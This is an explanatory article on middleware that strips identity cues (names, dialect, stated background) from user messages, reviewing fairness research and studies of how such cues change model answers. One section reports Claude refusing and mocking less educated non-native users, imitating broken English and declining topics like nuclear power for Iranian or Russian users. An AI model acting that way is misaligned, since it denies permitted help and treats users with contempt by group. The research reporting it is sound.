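# Removing identity cues from user messages to make AI assistants fairer and safer

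## What identity cues are and what removing them is meant to achieve

An identity cue is anything in a user's input to an AI assistant that signals a social group, such as a stated age, a first name, a dialect or a biographical detail. The assistant's large language model bases its answer on all the text it receives, so a cue can change the answer even when it is irrelevant to the question. Identity-blind middleware is software between the user and the model that removes or neutralizes such cues before the model answers. The reasoning is the same as for blind auditions and anonymous job applications.

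Suppose two people ask an assistant whether they should see a doctor about the same symptom. One writes "I have had unexplained weight loss for two days" and the other "I done had unexplained weight loss for two days". The first user writes Standard American English (SAE), the variety that US schools and media treat as the norm, and the second writes African American English (AAE). Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, put questions like this to three models in 14.8 million prompts, using only cases where the right advice doesn't depend on the user's race or gender.

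Without middleware, the model receives the two sentences as the users typed them. A middleware layer would intercept the second message and reword it to match the first, so the model would receive the same text from both users. Another language model usually does this rewording, which is called query rewriting.

An AI assistant's answer can change with the identity cue. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) shows a health question to which Google's Gemma 3 27B answered yes when it had no information about the user. The model also answered yes when the researchers supplied a man's name, but no when they supplied a woman's name or a unisex one.

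### Kinds of cue

An explicit cue is an identity that the user states outright, as in "I am a senior citizen". An implicit cue suggests an identity through wording, grammar, topic or association. First names are implicit cues because they correlate with gender, race and age but don't determine any of them. Weeber and colleagues took first names from North Carolina voter records and assigned a name to a group when 90% of the people with that name belonged to the group. They found no names that would mark a user as non-binary.

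Dialect and register (a style of writing, such as formal or informal, direct or hedged) affect the wording of the whole request. Software can delete a name without changing the question, but to remove a dialect it has to rewrite the question. Dialect is also an imprecise sign of race, since many Black Americans do not speak African American English (AAE) and some of its speakers are not Black.

Background details are the most scattered kind of identity cue. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) isolates them with 50 matched sets of five-turn conversations that never name the user's group. In the cued version, each user turn contains one detail, such as a food, hobby, cultural reference or habit. The neutral version has a filler in its place.

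Tonneau and colleagues also asked their models to guess the user's race from the cued prompts and allowed "unknown" as an answer. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 show that the cues signal a group unevenly.

| Kind of cue | Example with the weight-loss question | Black-cued prompts that GPT-5.2 labelled Black |
|---|---|---|
| Stated attribute | A stored note that the user is a Black male | 99.3% |
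| Name | A stored note that the user's name is Tyrone | 8.6–35.6%, depending on the list of names |
| Dialect | The question in AAE | 9.7% |
| Background in earlier turns | A previous exchange about converting a Cadillac Escalade to electric power | under 2% |

OLMo 2 7B, the smallest model in the study, never labelled an AAE prompt as Black, yet dialect changed its answers more than it changed any other model's. This suggests that even weak signals of identity matter, because wording can change the output without the model guessing the user's race. Different kinds of cue also shift answers in different directions. Across prompts, the shifts caused by names correlated at about 0.84 with those caused by stated attributes, while the shifts caused by AAE correlated at only about 0.49 with those caused by other cues. A layer designed to remove one kind of cue therefore offers little assurance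 about the others.

### How a cue reaches the model

The simplest way for an identity cue to reach the model is through the user's own messages. A user who wants help with a résumé, for example, usually pastes in a name along with it. In a long conversation, the model still receives the name even if it appeared several turns earlier. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), an OpenAI study, describes two other routes in ChatGPT: Custom Instructions, a profile that users can write about themselves, and Memory, which stores details for later chats. At the time of the study, ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats.

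A user's profile can affect answers on subjects unrelated to it. In *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), changing the user's race in a short bio changed an answer about anarchism in Algeria. The answer for a Singaporean user included Berber and Arab communities, while the one for a Black user focused on resistance to French colonialism and included good wishes for the user's sales work.

Memory has since come to depend less on what users choose to store. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* distinguishes details that a user has asked ChatGPT to remember from information it draws from past chats. OpenAI says that since April 2025 the system has also curated memories from chat history in the background. According to OpenAI's deletion instructions, a remembered detail can also be stored in archived chats, uploaded files or connected apps. The model may therefore receive information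 about a user's identity even when the user's message contains no cues. Middleware that cleans only the newest message leaves that information in place. Either the middleware has to process everything the model is about to receive, or the developer has to withhold the profile and the memories.

### Fairness toward the person asking

Most research on algorithmic fairness concerns people whom a system judges, such as loan applicants and defendants. Eloundou and colleagues call this third-person fairness and distinguish it from first-person fairness, which is fairness toward the user in the conversation. They draw this distinction because more people use chatbots to write their own résumés than to screen other people's. A single request can involve both kinds of fairness. If Lakisha asks for help with a reference letter for Emily, the answer affects both of them.

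Researchers test first-person fairness with counterfactual pairs, two versions of one request that differ only in an identity cue. The method follows a social science tradition of varying the name on otherwise similar job applications, and computer scientists have also used it to test text classifiers. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018) examined a toxicity classifier that rated "Some people are gay" 98% likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" 2% likely. The paper defines a classifier f as counterfactually fair if |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε for every text x and every counterfactual version x′, where ε is a tolerance the developer picks.

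Chatbots complicate the test because the same prompt can produce a different answer each time. Eloundou and colleagues discuss a request for ECE projects, which could mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. If the model picks each meaning half the time, whatever the user's name, a quarter of all pairs will give the woman education and the man engineering, which looks like a stereotype. Another quarter will do the reverse, so the name has no net effect. A single pair of answers is therefore no evidence of bias, and a proper test compares the distributions of answers for each name over many runs.

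Some pairs of messages that differ only in the identity they mention should get different scores. Garg and colleagues give the example of "That's so gay" and "That's so straight". The first is a common insult and the second is not, so equal scores would fail the people the insult targets. Someone has to decide by judgment rather than by formula whether identity matters to each kind of request.

### Leaving the attribute out

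Middleware that removes identity cues is a version of an old rule called fairness through unawareness. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) says a procedure meets this rule if it does not explicitly use protected attributes, such as race or sex, to reach its decision. *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (2023) applies the definition to language models by requiring the output to be the same whether or not the input includes the social group.

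The standard objection is that removing group labels leaves proxies, which are other features that predict group membership. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) call ignoring group labels "fairness through blindness" and argue that redundant encodings defeat it. For example, deleting the sex field from a social media profile does little if months of online activity indicate the user's sex. They instead define fairness as treating similar people similarly. For any two people x and y, the distance between their distributions of outcomes may not exceed d(x, y), a publicly agreed measure of how much they differ for the task at hand.

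Kusner and colleagues also show that leaving the attribute out can create unfairness. In their example, an insurer wants to predict accidents. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that looks only at the car's color satisfies unawareness but overcharges that group. If the relationships are linear, an insurer that knows both color and race can subtract the part of the color preference associated with race and recover aggressiveness, the only factor that should count.

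Their remedy, counterfactual fairness, requires the prediction about a person to have the same distribution in the actual world and in a world where that person belonged to another group. In symbols, P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) for every outcome y and every alternative group a′. Ŷ is the prediction, A the protected attribute, X the person's other observed features and U the unobserved background factors, which stay fixed while everything that A causes changes with A. A counterfactual pair tests a much weaker condition, because swapping a name holds the rest of the message constant, whereas a person who had grown up in another group might also phrase the question differently or ask another one.

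*The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) concludes that unawareness is impossible for language models, because sensitive attributes pervade the training text and models readily infer an author's age, gender and location. The first reason has less force against middleware, because the model can know about social groups as long as it cannot tell which group the current user belongs to. The second reason, that models can infer such attributes from what a user writes, applies in full.

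### A number for the gap

Studies of middleware need one figure for how much answer quality varies with identity. The usual choice is personalization bias (PB), a term that Vijjini, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi (2024), in *Exploring Safety-Utility Trade-Offs in Personalized Language Models*, introduced for changes in a model's performance once it knows who the user is. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation*, whose three-stage framework removes identities that users state, compute it as the average distance from the mean:

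PB = (1/n) × sum of |s_i − mean|

Here n is the number of identities and s_i is the model's score when the user has identity i. If the model scores 80, 78 and 82 for three identities, the mean is 80, the distances from it are 0, 2 and 2, and PB is their average, 4/3, or about 1.33 points.

Vijjini and colleagues had defined PB as the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. The same three scores then give 1.63, so PB values from the two papers are not comparable. The gap between the formulas widens when one group fares much worse than the others. If 17 identities score 80 and one scores 62, the mean is 79, and PB is 1.89 by the first formula and 4.12 by the second. Readers can't tell from either figure that a single group is 18 points behind the rest, so a low PB should be read alongside the worst score.

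PB also doesn't measure how good the scores are. Scores of 40, 38 and 42 give the same PB of 1.33, and a model that scores 20 for everyone has a PB of zero.

### Equality by construction, and how it fails

If middleware rewrites both versions of a request into the same text, and the model receives nothing else that differs, then the model's answers to the two users have the same distribution. This holds for any model, however biased, and requires no retraining or access to the model's internals. Garg and colleagues used the same reasoning when they replaced every identity term on a list with one placeholder, which guarantees equal scores for any two texts that differ only in those terms.

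A weaker guarantee covers rewriters that sometimes fail to remove the cues. Dwork and colleagues point out that further processing, even if random, preserves their fairness condition. In middleware, the rewriter produces a distribution over texts, and the model does the further processing. Suppose the distributions for the two users differ by at most 5 percentage points in the probability they give to any set of texts. Then the model's chance of refusing, or of recommending a doctor, can differ by at most 5 points between those users.

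However, the guarantee holds only when the text is identical. In the ECE example, the split between education and engineering answers differed with the user's name, but the difference disappeared when Eloundou and colleagues changed "5" to "some" in the request. If one word can have that effect, two rewrites without identity cues that differ by a word may still get different answers, and the only way to find out is to measure.

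Identity cues can remain after a message is rewritten. Replacing "Christians" and "Jews" with Garg and colleagues' placeholder doesn't make "Christians go to church" and "Jews go to temple" identical, because "church" and "temple" still indicate the religion. Zhang and colleagues' framework covers only stated identities, so it doesn't remove indirect cues such as a dialect or a hobby that suggests the user's identity.

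The rewriter can also delete information the answer needs. Zhang and colleagues report a case where it changed a question about what it means when a woman has short hair into one about a person with short hair. Anthis and colleagues give a subtler example, a sentence saying that Alice had an easy time on a trip to South America because she grew up in Portugal. If "a country" replaces "Portugal", the sentence is still grammatical, but the reader can no longer work out that Alice went to Brazil.

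Finally, a system can treat everyone equally by giving everyone equally poor answers. Dwork and colleagues observe that giving all people the same distribution of outcomes always satisfies their condition, and Eloundou and colleagues note that a chatbot that never responds has zero name bias. A fall in PB therefore counts in middleware's favor only if the answers stay as good as those the model gives to prompts with no identity in them. Zhang and colleagues make this comparison alongside their bias scores.

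## How stated identity, names and ways of writing change answer quality

Middleware that removes identity cues can improve answers only as much as those cues worsen them, and that effect varies greatly by cue. First names have had almost no measurable effect on answer quality, while dialect and non-native English have lowered some models' accuracy by more than ten percentage points.

### Stated background

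Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, tested how a short biography of the user, placed before a question, affects a model's answers. The biographies varied the user's education, English proficiency and country of origin. GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude Opus and Meta's Llama 3 8B answered 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, and 1,000 from SciQ, a collection of science exam questions. Each model answered the questions with each biography and, as a control, with no biography.

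On TruthfulQA, all three models were significantly less accurate for less educated users and for non-native speakers than in the control. The effects were weaker on SciQ. Claude was less accurate for less educated users, but GPT-4's small losses were not statistically significant, and Llama 3's loss was marginally significant only for less educated non-native speakers. Overall, accuracy fell most for users who were both less educated and non-native speakers.

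Country of origin mattered mainly in combination with education. When the biographies described highly educated people from the United States, Iran and China, GPT-4 and Llama 3 did about equally well for all three groups, but Claude did worse for the Iranians on both question sets. With less educated people from the same countries, Claude's accuracy fell on both sets, while GPT-4's and Llama 3's fell on SciQ but not on TruthfulQA. GPT-4 had shown the opposite pattern in the first experiment, losing accuracy on TruthfulQA but not on SciQ. Accuracy therefore seems to depend on the wording of a biography as well as the education it states.

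Claude refused to answer less educated foreign users almost 11% of the time, compared with 3.61% in the control, while GPT-4 and Llama 3 refused these users no more often than anyone else. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found condescending or mocking language in 43.74% of Claude's responses to less educated users, compared with under 1% for highly educated ones. Some responses imitated broken English, and one told the user that the terminology seemed to be outside the experience of someone from a small village. Claude answered many of the same questions correctly for other users, so it could have answered them here. It also refused questions on certain topics, including nuclear power, anatomy and the 9/11 attacks, for less educated users from Iran or Russia.

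Poole-Dayan and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that training on human ratings is partly responsible. Raters who know little about a subject may prefer answers that confirm what they already believe, and a model may learn to decline questions to avoid misinforming people who seem unlikely to recognize an error. They also warn that a language model wrote many of the biographies and that such texts tend to be caricatures, which may have exaggerated the results. Few people begin a chat by describing their schooling, although a memory feature can supply similar details without the user typing them. All three models date from 2024 or earlier, so the study is better evidence that a biography can change a model's answers than of how large the effect is today.

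Tonneau and colleagues included a newer model, GPT-5.2, in their experiments on health, salary and legal questions, but they varied race and gender, not education. Averaged over their three models, the shifts in answers for Black users and for White users correlated at about 0.89 when a label stated the user's race and about 0.99 when a name suggested it. The models thus distinguished the two groups more with labels than with names.

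### Names

Eloundou and colleagues replayed the first messages of real ChatGPT conversations to six OpenAI models under different first names. The tests covered 66 common tasks, two genders and four races. A language model compared the pairs of responses, and human raters checked a sample of its judgments. The researchers found no statistically significant difference in accuracy, clarity or any other measure of quality between women's and men's names or between names associated with different races.

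Names occasionally led to stereotyped answers, for example if a model advised Mary to become a nurse and John to become a doctor. Since chance alone produces some such pairs of answers, Eloundou and colleagues subtracted the rate of pairs that reversed the stereotype. The net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% of pairs on a random sample of English prompts. Rates were highest on open-ended tasks such as writing a story, where the older GPT-3.5 Turbo exceeded 2%. Every other model stayed below 1% on every task.

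Harmful racial stereotypes were generally even rarer, except in restaurant recommendations, where a model might suggest an Asian restaurant to someone with an Asian-sounding name. The figures for race are less reliable than those for gender because the language model's ratings matched human ratings less closely.

Training partly explains the low rates. In comparisons by Eloundou and colleagues, biases were roughly 3 to 12 times larger before reinforcement learning, the stage that steers a model toward preferred answers. When asked "What is 44:4", an early version of GPT-4o mini described a ratio of adults to infants to a user named Melissa, but chromosomes and genetic algorithms to a user named Anthony. The finished model answered 11 to both.

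Tonneau and colleagues found something similar. Using names from three separate lists, they found that average outcomes for Black-associated and White-associated names were close to equal. Adding a name did change answers to individual questions, but names from both groups changed them in nearly the same way, with a correlation of 0.99. Deleting names would mostly remove a shift that the two groups share and do little to bring their answers closer together.

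### Dialect

The evidence on dialect is less reassuring. *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks* (Lin, Mao and colleagues, 2024) introduced ReDial, a test made of 1,216 pairs of questions, with one version in SAE and the other in AAE. The SAE questions came from seven established benchmarks in coding, mathematics, logic and planning, and 13 hired AAE speakers rewrote them. Other AAE speakers checked that the rewrites sounded natural, and people who do not speak AAE checked that no essential information was missing. Every question has a known correct answer, so a lower score means a worse answer, not just a different one.

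The team ran 13 models between September and December 2024. Averaged over all of them, the share of correct answers fell from 59.7% in SAE to 52.9% in AAE. The drop was statistically significant for every model except Llama 3 8B. These are the results for five of the models, without any instruction to reason step by step:

| Model | Correct in SAE | Correct in AAE | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
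| o1 (preview version) | 89.2% | 86.6% | −2.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5% | 81.0% | −5.5 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 71.6% | −11.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 66.3% | 59.9% | −6.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 48.9% | 48.0% | −0.9 |

About four-fifths of GPT-4o's gap comes from 240 planning problems, in which the model has to work out from a description which steps of a job can overlap and how long the whole job takes. On these, GPT-4o's score fell from 78.3% to 31.2%. When the prompt also told it to think step by step, its score fell only from 76.2% to 66.2%, and its overall gap shrank to 4.3 points. But the same instruction widened the older GPT-4's gap from 6.7 to 11.5 points. o1, which reasons before answering without being told to, had the smallest of the significant gaps, which suggests that GPT-4o's figure may overstate the gap in newer models that reason by default.

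AAE may lower the scores because it was less common in the models' training data and is harder for them to process. Lin and colleagues tested this by adding typos to the SAE questions until they were as hard for three of the models to predict as the AAE versions. The two larger models still did worse on the AAE. Inserting grammatical features of AAE by rule also lowered scores, but by less than the human rewrites did.

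Part of the remaining difference seems to come from whole phrases. An AAE speaker might write "wrap it up" where the SAE question had "encode the answer", which grammatical rules don't cover. In one coding question, an annotator wrote "you gon' write a python function" followed by the function's name. GPT-4o read this as a general statement and missed the instruction to use that name. Studies that produce AAE by applying a few grammatical rules may therefore underestimate the problem.

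Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations*, used a language model instead of human writers to convert questions into AAE, which let them cover many more subjects. They gave seven models 2,850 questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and 1,333 logic questions from the Big-Bench Hard benchmark. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 71.1% in the social sciences and from 80.4% to 68.7% in the humanities. In science and engineering subjects it fell less, from 82.1% to 74.5%. On the logic questions, accuracy fell by only 1.8 points, which is within the margin of error.

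The answers to AAE questions were also less stable. When the researchers asked GPT-4 Turbo 100 of the MMLU questions ten times each, the entropy of its answers was 0.54 for questions in SAE and 0.90 for questions in AAE. Entropy is zero if a model always picks the same option and grows as its choices vary more. An AAE speaker who asks a question once is therefore more likely to get an answer that the model would not give again.

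Automatic conversion may have changed the meaning of some questions, which would lower scores for reasons unrelated to dialect. The team's AAE-speaking raters gave the converter's sentences 7.97 out of 10 for realism, and translating the questions back into SAE showed 93.7% semantic equivalence. ReDial gives a more reliable estimate of the size of the gap, while Zhou, Wan and colleagues' study adds evidence that the gap varies by subject.

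### Non-native English

Non-native English appears to reduce accuracy at least as much as AAE does. *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos* (2026) tested models on versions of MMLU written in English as a second language. GPT-5.2 answered 85.7% of the original questions correctly, but only 73.7% on the version associated with French speakers and 68.8% on the one associated with Arabic speakers. Its scores on the German, Japanese and Mandarin versions fell in between. DeepSeek 3.2 dropped from 83.6% to between 65.9% and 69.6% on the same five versions.

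Spelling mistakes cannot account for losses of that size, since typos alone, at the highest rate in the study, lowered GPT-5.2's score only from 85.7% to 80.8%. As with AAE, however, conversion can make a multiple-choice question less clear and so harder for any reader, which may partly explain why a strong model lost 12 to 17 points.

Everyday requests rarely have an answer key, so Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, studied the quality of help with writing. They took real requests that users had typed in Chinese and had a language model translate them into English at four levels of fluency, applied separately to content, organization, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics (spelling, punctuation and formatting). Then 34 models with downloadable weights responded to 5,000 of the resulting prompts. A language model scored the responses from one to five. It was given a good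 translation of the original request so that it could judge them against what the user had meant to ask.

A one-level improvement in a single dimension of fluency was associated with a gain of 0.04 to 0.14 points in quality, compared with about 0.21 points for a tenfold increase in model size. Moving from the lowest to the highest level in the most influential dimension would therefore be associated with roughly twice the gain of a tenfold increase in model size. The scores are imprecise, since the language model's ratings correlated at only 0.55 with those of two human annotators.

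The models' responses tended to mirror broader qualities of a prompt, such as poor organization and a narrow vocabulary, but did not copy its spelling and grammar mistakes. This matters most to people who use an assistant because they find it hard to write well in English.

Content and mechanics had the largest effects on quality. Middleware could fix mechanics by correcting spelling and punctuation. But the low-content prompts express vaguer ideas with fewer details, so some of the quality loss may come from missing information, which a rewriter could restore only by guessing.

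### Hedged and direct requests

Native speakers of standard English also differ in register. Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, studied features that linguists have found more often in women's writing, such as hedges ("maybe", "I think"), tag questions ("isn't it?"), collective words ("we", "our") and expressive adjectives. They collected 427 real workplace requests (200 for emails, 200 for job applications and 27 for resignation letters). GPT-4 rewrote each request twice, once with more of these features and once more directly, and four models responded to both versions.

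The hedged requests tended to get plainer responses, with shorter words and higher readability scores. This pattern was clearest in emails and job applications, but it varied by model, and Mistral 7B's job applications showed few differences. GPT-4's emails and job applications were also less formal when the request was hedged. Simple imitation explains little of this, because the formality of a request accounted for at most about 8% of the variation in the formality of the response. The hedged requests also contained far more polite wording, but the responses to them were no more polite.

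Van Koevering and Field compared register with an explicit sign of gender by adding an instruction to sign off with a common woman's or man's name. The names had no significant effect on any measure of complexity, but register still had a small effect in emails and job applications. Direct requests produced text that was harder to read than hedged requests did, by about 0.4 school grades for job applications and about 0.3 for emails.

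They also looked for both signals inside a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, using probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property of the prompt from the model's internal activations. At layer 5 of 28, a probe told hedged from direct requests with an accuracy of 0.988. The best accuracy for telling women's sign-off names from men's was 0.717, at the same layer. Guessing would score about 0.5 in both cases.

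Van Koevering and Field suggest that models may be using register as a proxy for gender. The probe results offer little support for this. The hedged email requests contained nine hedges on average and the direct ones about three, so a classifier could tell them apart by their wording without using gender. Van Koevering and Field also report that the model represents register and name gender largely independently, although both are easiest to detect at the same layer. If the model were treating hedged requests as women's requests, the two representations would probably overlap more.

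The rewriting itself may also have contributed to the differences. Human raters found the hedged versions less realistic than the direct ones, rating them 3.35 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.33. Some hedged versions also changed the task. One user had asked for an improved cover letter for a sailing instructor, and the hedged rewrite added that the letter should bring out the instructor's passion for the water. Following that added instruction would change the letter even if the hedging had no effect.

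### Whether a plainer answer is a worse one

A plainer email may well be a better one. Readability formulas count syllables and sentence lengths, so text with short words scores well whether or not it does its job. In a preliminary check, Van Koevering and Field had GPT-4 compare 105 pairs of job applications and resignation letters it had written, with one response in each pair to a direct request and one to a hedged request. GPT-4 said the writer seemed more competent in the response to the direct request 25 times and in the response to the hedged request 11 times, and it called 67 pairs a tie. The results for intelligence were similar, and those for seniority and power were closer to even. This is weak evidence that hedging puts users at a disadvantage, since it comes from one model's single judgment of each pair and covers no emails.

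When questions were in AAE, GPT-4's explanations were easier to read, by 8 points on a 100-point readability scale, and its answers were 10.7 percentage points less accurate. When Zhou, Wan and colleagues added instructions about readability to the prompt, the readability gap shrank to 2.7 points, but the accuracy gap only fell to 9.9 percentage points.

So a difference in style should not count as a loss of quality without further evidence. The losses for dialect and non-native English are well supported because researchers checked the answers against a key. For hedged requests, whether a plainer answer is worse depends on what the document is for. A plainer letter could hurt an applicant if the employer expects formal prose, or help if the employer prefers directness. Van Koevering and Field therefore propose training models to write for the document's reader instead of adapting to the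 register of the request.

### The same group under different cues

Different cues for the same group shift answers differently, so Tonneau and colleagues also checked whether the cues lead to the same conclusion about bias. For each of their three models and three subjects, they compared outcomes for Black and White users under each cue.

In eight of the nine combinations of model and subject, the direction of the racial gap depended on the cue. Black users had the higher outcome with at least one cue and White users with another, and the confidence intervals did not overlap. The direction of the gender gap also depended on the cue in eight of the nine combinations. An auditor who used just one cue would have disagreed with the majority of cues about the direction of the gap in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender. For race, dialect differed from the majority most often, in six of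 the nine combinations, while names rarely did.

The kind of cue can affect answers more than the group it signals. The shifts in answers for Black and White users correlated at about 0.98 under the same kind of cue, but the shifts for a single group correlated at only about 0.66 across different kinds of cue. In a smaller experiment, GPT-5.2 answered yes to between 72.1% and 92.3% of health questions depending on the kind of cue, and the average salary it recommended ranged from $81,700 to $93,600. Running the same prompts again changed these averages far less, so chance does not explain the spread.

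One reason is that identity cues also change other features of the prompt. An earlier conversation makes it longer and more complex, while AAE lowers its measured reading level. Reading level predicted the models' answers in all nine combinations, even after the researchers accounted for race. The models' guesses about the user's race also predicted answers in seven of the nine. For instance, GPT-5.2 recommended salaries about $1,240 higher when it labelled the writer Black than when it labelled the writer White, so the gaps do not all disadvantage the group one might expect.

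The models in these experiments could answer only with yes, no or a number, and GPT-5.2 ran with its reasoning switched off. The experiments had no answer key, so they show that answers differ but not who gets the worse ones. The short answer format does not seem to cause the dependence on cues, because Tonneau and colleagues note that Haq and Saldías (2026) also found it in open-ended responses. The practical risk for middleware is testing it only with names. Such a test would find a small gap both before and after the middleware removes identity cues, even if the middleware did nothing for users who write in AAE.

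## Detecting and removing identities that users state

A stated identity is the easiest cue to remove because it is usually in its own phrase or sentence. Software can delete "I am a senior citizen" and leave the rest of the message unchanged. Knowing when to delete it is harder because the same words can be irrelevant to one question and essential to another.

Zhang and colleagues' framework, Identity-Robust Generation, makes this decision separately for each message. Its first stage removes irrelevant identities, its second generates an answer, and an optional third adapts the answer's style to the user.

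### How the framework decides what to delete

A recognizer called GLiNER2 first marks every phrase that fits a preset category, such as age, race, education or gender. A language model then receives the message with a list of these phrases and judges whether deleting each one would change the information needed to answer the question.

In the second stage, a language model deletes the clauses or sentences that contain irrelevant identities, copies essential identities word for word, and leaves the rest of the message unchanged. The model uses a single prompt to judge which identities are essential and rewrite the message. The assistant then answers the rewritten message.

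In one of the paper's examples, a user says "I am a high school student" and asks what the sign of the covenant is for Jewish males. The method removes the first sentence because the answer doesn't depend on the user's education. It keeps "Jewish males" because the question makes no sense without it. If a user with a PhD asked the same question, the model would receive the same text and could not tell the two users apart.

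Suppose a user writes "I have a PhD. What salary should I ask for in my first job as a chemist?" Education is a legitimate reason for a difference in pay, and Tonneau and colleagues included it in their salary questions along with job title, location and experience. Deleting it would change facts the answer depends on, so the framework should pass the message on unchanged. But any other effects of mentioning a PhD would also remain, such as how careful or respectful the model might be.

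The prompt defines an identity as critical if the answer would be entirely different without it, and as non-critical if the model could answer in essentially the same way. Many identities fit neither definition because they change only part of the answer. The prompt's rule for uncertain cases is to keep the identity, which preserves the meaning of the question but makes equal treatment less likely.

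The recognizer detects only phrases that name an identity, so implicit cues such as dialect stay in the message. Zhang and colleagues leave these cues to future research and note that handling them would require a way to tell whether the model has inferred an identity.

### The experiment

The researchers put 18 identities in front of each question, in the form "I am" followed by the identity. The identities covered education, religion, race, career, age and gender. Three models with downloadable weights answered the questions: Llama 3.3 70B, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3 8B.

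The final version of the paper, which appeared in July 2026 at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), uses four benchmarks. It takes 790 two-option questions from TruthfulQA, 2,500 ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), and 5,000 ambiguous questions from AmbigQA, for which a model has to list each interpretation with its answer. The fourth benchmark, Do-Not-Answer, consists of 939 requests that a model should refuse. The January preprint had tested refusals with StrongReject, a set of 313 harmful prompts.

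Zhang and colleagues compared the framework with plain prompting and with a system instruction to answer without using or assuming any user identity. Relative to plain prompting, the framework reduced personalization bias (PB) by 77% on TruthfulQA, 89% on MMLU-Pro, 73% on AmbigQA and 45% on Do-Not-Answer. The system instruction reduced PB by 11%, 73% and 10% on the first three and increased it by 11% on Do-Not-Answer.

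The preprint by Zhang and colleagues gives the scores for each model, and the reductions it reports on the three shared benchmarks match those in the final version. PB is in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Model | Plain prompt | Instruction to ignore identity | Irrelevant identities removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Llama 3.3 | 0.894 | 0.729 | 0.148 |
| TruthfulQA | gpt-oss | 1.504 | 1.547 | 0.346 |
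| TruthfulQA | Qwen3 | 0.864 | 0.625 | 0.241 |
| MMLU-Pro | Llama 3.3 | 0.350 | 0.366 | 0.165 |
| MMLU-Pro | gpt-oss | 4.483 | 0.608 | 0.252 |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen3 | 0.523 | 0.490 | 0.196 |
| AmbigQA | Llama 3.3 | 0.402 | 0.337 | 0.113 |
| AmbigQA | gpt-oss | 0.645 | 0.467 | 0.171 |
| AmbigQA | Qwen3 | 0.470 | 0.557 | 0.131 |
| StrongReject | Llama 3.3 | 0.384 | 0.444 | 0.179 |
| StrongReject | gpt-oss | 0.831 | 1.413 | 0.325 |
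| StrongReject | Qwen3 | 0.408 | 0.282 | 0.201 |

The framework had the lowest PB in all twelve rows. PB was higher with the instruction than with plain prompting in five rows, including two of the three StrongReject rows, where the instruction raised bias by 32% overall. Factual accuracy and the handling of ambiguous questions varied most with the user's education, while refusals varied most with employment.

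The average reduction fell from 77% in the preprint to 66.3% in the final paper. The new refusal benchmark explains only a small part of this drop. A simple average over models and benchmarks gives 69% for the twelve reductions in the table, and replacing the StrongReject results with the 45% for Do-Not-Answer lowers it to 66%, which matches the final paper. The same method does not produce 77% from the preprint's own table, so the rest of the drop probably comes from a change in how the researchers calculated the average.

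### Other models, phrasings and defenses

The final paper adds two defenses. Re-prompting asks the model to remove bias from its previous answer, and dual direction prompting steers it toward facts that do not depend on social groups. On TruthfulQA, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a PB of 0.589 with plain prompting, 0.559 with the instruction, 0.312 with re-prompting, 0.227 with dual direction prompting and 0.114 with the framework. Its accuracy was about 97% in every case.

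Other methods sometimes had a lower PB than the framework. When the identity was stated as "I am a person of" followed by a category and a group, Llama 3.3 had a PB of 0.243 with dual direction prompting and 0.335 with the framework. Zhang and colleagues also tested Qwen3 with four combined identities, such as a middle-aged Muslim or an unemployed man. The framework had the lowest PB on three benchmarks, but on Do-Not-Answer the instruction had a PB of 0.200, compared with 0.259 for the framework.

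They conclude from this test that combining identities can amplify bias, but the scores give little support for that. With plain prompting, Qwen3's PB was lower for the combined identities than for the 18 single ones on both TruthfulQA (0.712 against 0.864) and AmbigQA (0.426 against 0.470).

A more realistic test used three phrases from real chats: "I am interning at a company", "I was born in 1985" and "As a father". With plain prompting, these changed Llama 3.3's accuracy on TruthfulQA by 0.8, 2.1 and 0.9 points compared with no identity. With the framework, each change was below 0.2 points. This is encouraging because none of the phrases was among the 18 identities, but three phrases are a small sample of what users say about themselves.

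### How large the gaps were

Ten of the twelve gaps under plain prompting were below one percentage point. Llama 3.3's PB of 0.894 on TruthfulQA equals about seven questions out of 790, and the framework reduced it to about one. On StrongReject, the three models' average PB fell by 57%, which is a change of one prompt out of 313, from the equivalent of 1.7 prompts to 0.7.

The large exception is gpt-oss on MMLU-Pro, with a PB of 4.483. This model also accounts for most of the instruction's apparent success on that benchmark. For the other two models, the instruction reduced total PB there by just 2%, while the framework reduced it by 59%.

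Part of the gap for gpt-oss may come from a limit on response length rather than from knowledge or fairness. The model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and the researchers limited every response to 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), so some responses to difficult questions may have reached the limit before the answer. If certain identities made the model reason longer, they would have lowered its score in this setup but perhaps not in ordinary use.

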